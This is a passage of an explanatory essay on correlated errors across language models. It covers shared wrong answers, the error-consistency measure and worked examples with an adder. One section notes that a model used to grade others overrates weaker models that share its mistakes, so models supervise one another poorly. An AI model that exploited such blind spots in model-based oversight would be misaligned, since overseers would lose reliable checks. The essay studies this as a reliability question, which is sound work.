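- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote had no way of identifying which one.
- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines models that judge which of two answers is better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Gemini. Between leading models and open ones, it was only 0.07.
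- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. No vote can be right on a question that every model gets wrong.

Chen's result also shows that comparing models two at a time can understate the risk. A statistical model fitted to pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail together on only 2.3% of the problems. But seventeen cases is a small sample, and an error in the answer key or automatic marking would look like a shared failure.

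Shared errors can make models poor supervisors of one another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used to mark other models' answers overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. They also simulated 20 firms that each ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, expected from random rankings. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so errors may not explain the whole difference, but when one model wrongly rejects an applicant, others are likely to make the same mistake.

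Whether shared errors are worse than independent ones depends on how many systems must fail to cause serious harm. Suppose that ten systems each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, at least one system fails on 65% of occasions, but all ten almost never fail together. If they always fail together, no system fails on 90% of occasions, and all ten fail on the other 10%. Independent errors are therefore worse if a single failure is enough to cause serious harm, as with a leak of private data, while shared errors are worse if the systems are supposed to back each other up.

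### Measuring whether two models fail together

Two accurate models will agree on most questions just because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure called error consistency:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is what independent models with the same accuracies, p₁ and p₂, would produce:

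expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

The result is 1 if the models always succeed and fail together, 0 if they do so as often as chance would predict, and negative if they do so less often than that.

Two of the Collatz models, which wrote their numbers in bases 15 and 17, make a good example. Charton and Narayanan found that both were right on 80,997 of 100,000 inputs and both wrong on 16,955, so they agreed on 97,952. Their accuracies were 82.0% and 81.9%, which gives an expected agreement of 0.704. The error consistency is therefore

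(0.980 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704) ≈ 0.93.

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with image-recognition networks and found error consistency close to 0 in two of their experiments, although the networks were highly consistent with one another. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and newer models on images unlike the models' training data. So a person may be a better check on a model than a second model, even if the person is no more accurate.

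Like any measure based only on outputs, high error consistency doesn't prove that two systems work in the same way. Nor does it show that two models make the same mistakes, since Goel and colleagues point out that two different wrong answers to a question count as agreement. Their own measure counts only identical answers. If every question has m options and each model gives one answer, the expected agreement becomes

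p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(m − 1).

The Collatz models probably make many of the same mistakes. In each base, about 75% of the errors were the right answer multiplied by a power of two. If both models had learned the same limits, as their accuracies suggest, they would give the same wrong numbers in those cases.

### Both measures applied to the adder

The three-digit adder's error-incoherence on sums with longer numbers is 0 if it always writes its most probable digit. For 1,349 + 2,705, it gives 1,054 every time instead of 4,054, so the squared error is 3,000², all of it bias. On three-digit sums, there is no error to split into bias and variance, so the measure is undefined.

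This 0 doesn't by itself show that the errors follow a rule, because any model that always gives its most probable answer would also score 0. The traditional version of variance, which compares separately trained models, is a better test. The adder's rule held across model sizes and training sets, so the variance between such models should also be close to 0, and a vote among them would return 1,054.

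Error consistency has to be measured on a test set that includes sums the adder can do, because if two systems get everything wrong, the expected agreement is 1 and the formula gives 0/0. Half of the sums in the table's test therefore use only numbers below 1,000, and the other half include at least one larger number. For the version of error consistency that counts only identical answers, the table treats every possible total as an option, so two wrong answers would almost never match by chance.

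| System compared with the adder | Error consistency | Counting only identical answers |
|---|---|---|
| A second adder with the same rule | 1 | 1 |
| A program that adds numbers below 1,000 and otherwise answers 5 | 1 | About 0.33 |
| A program that always adds correctly | 0 | 0 |

The first measure can't distinguish the program that answers 5 from a second adder, but the second measure separates them because their wrong answers almost never match. A program that is always right gets 0 when compared with any imperfect model, since its successes can't depend on which inputs the other model gets wrong. The 0 in the last row therefore doesn't mean that the adder has learned nothing about addition.

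For someone who knows the rule, the adder's errors are about as safe as errors can be. On numbers below 10,000, a wrong sum is never off by more than 18,000, and sending every sum with a number above 999 to another program would avoid all the errors. Someone who doesn't know the rule could run the adder again or try a second adder, but both would give 1,054 for 1,349 + 2,705. A better check would be to compare the total with 2,705, since the correct total must be larger.
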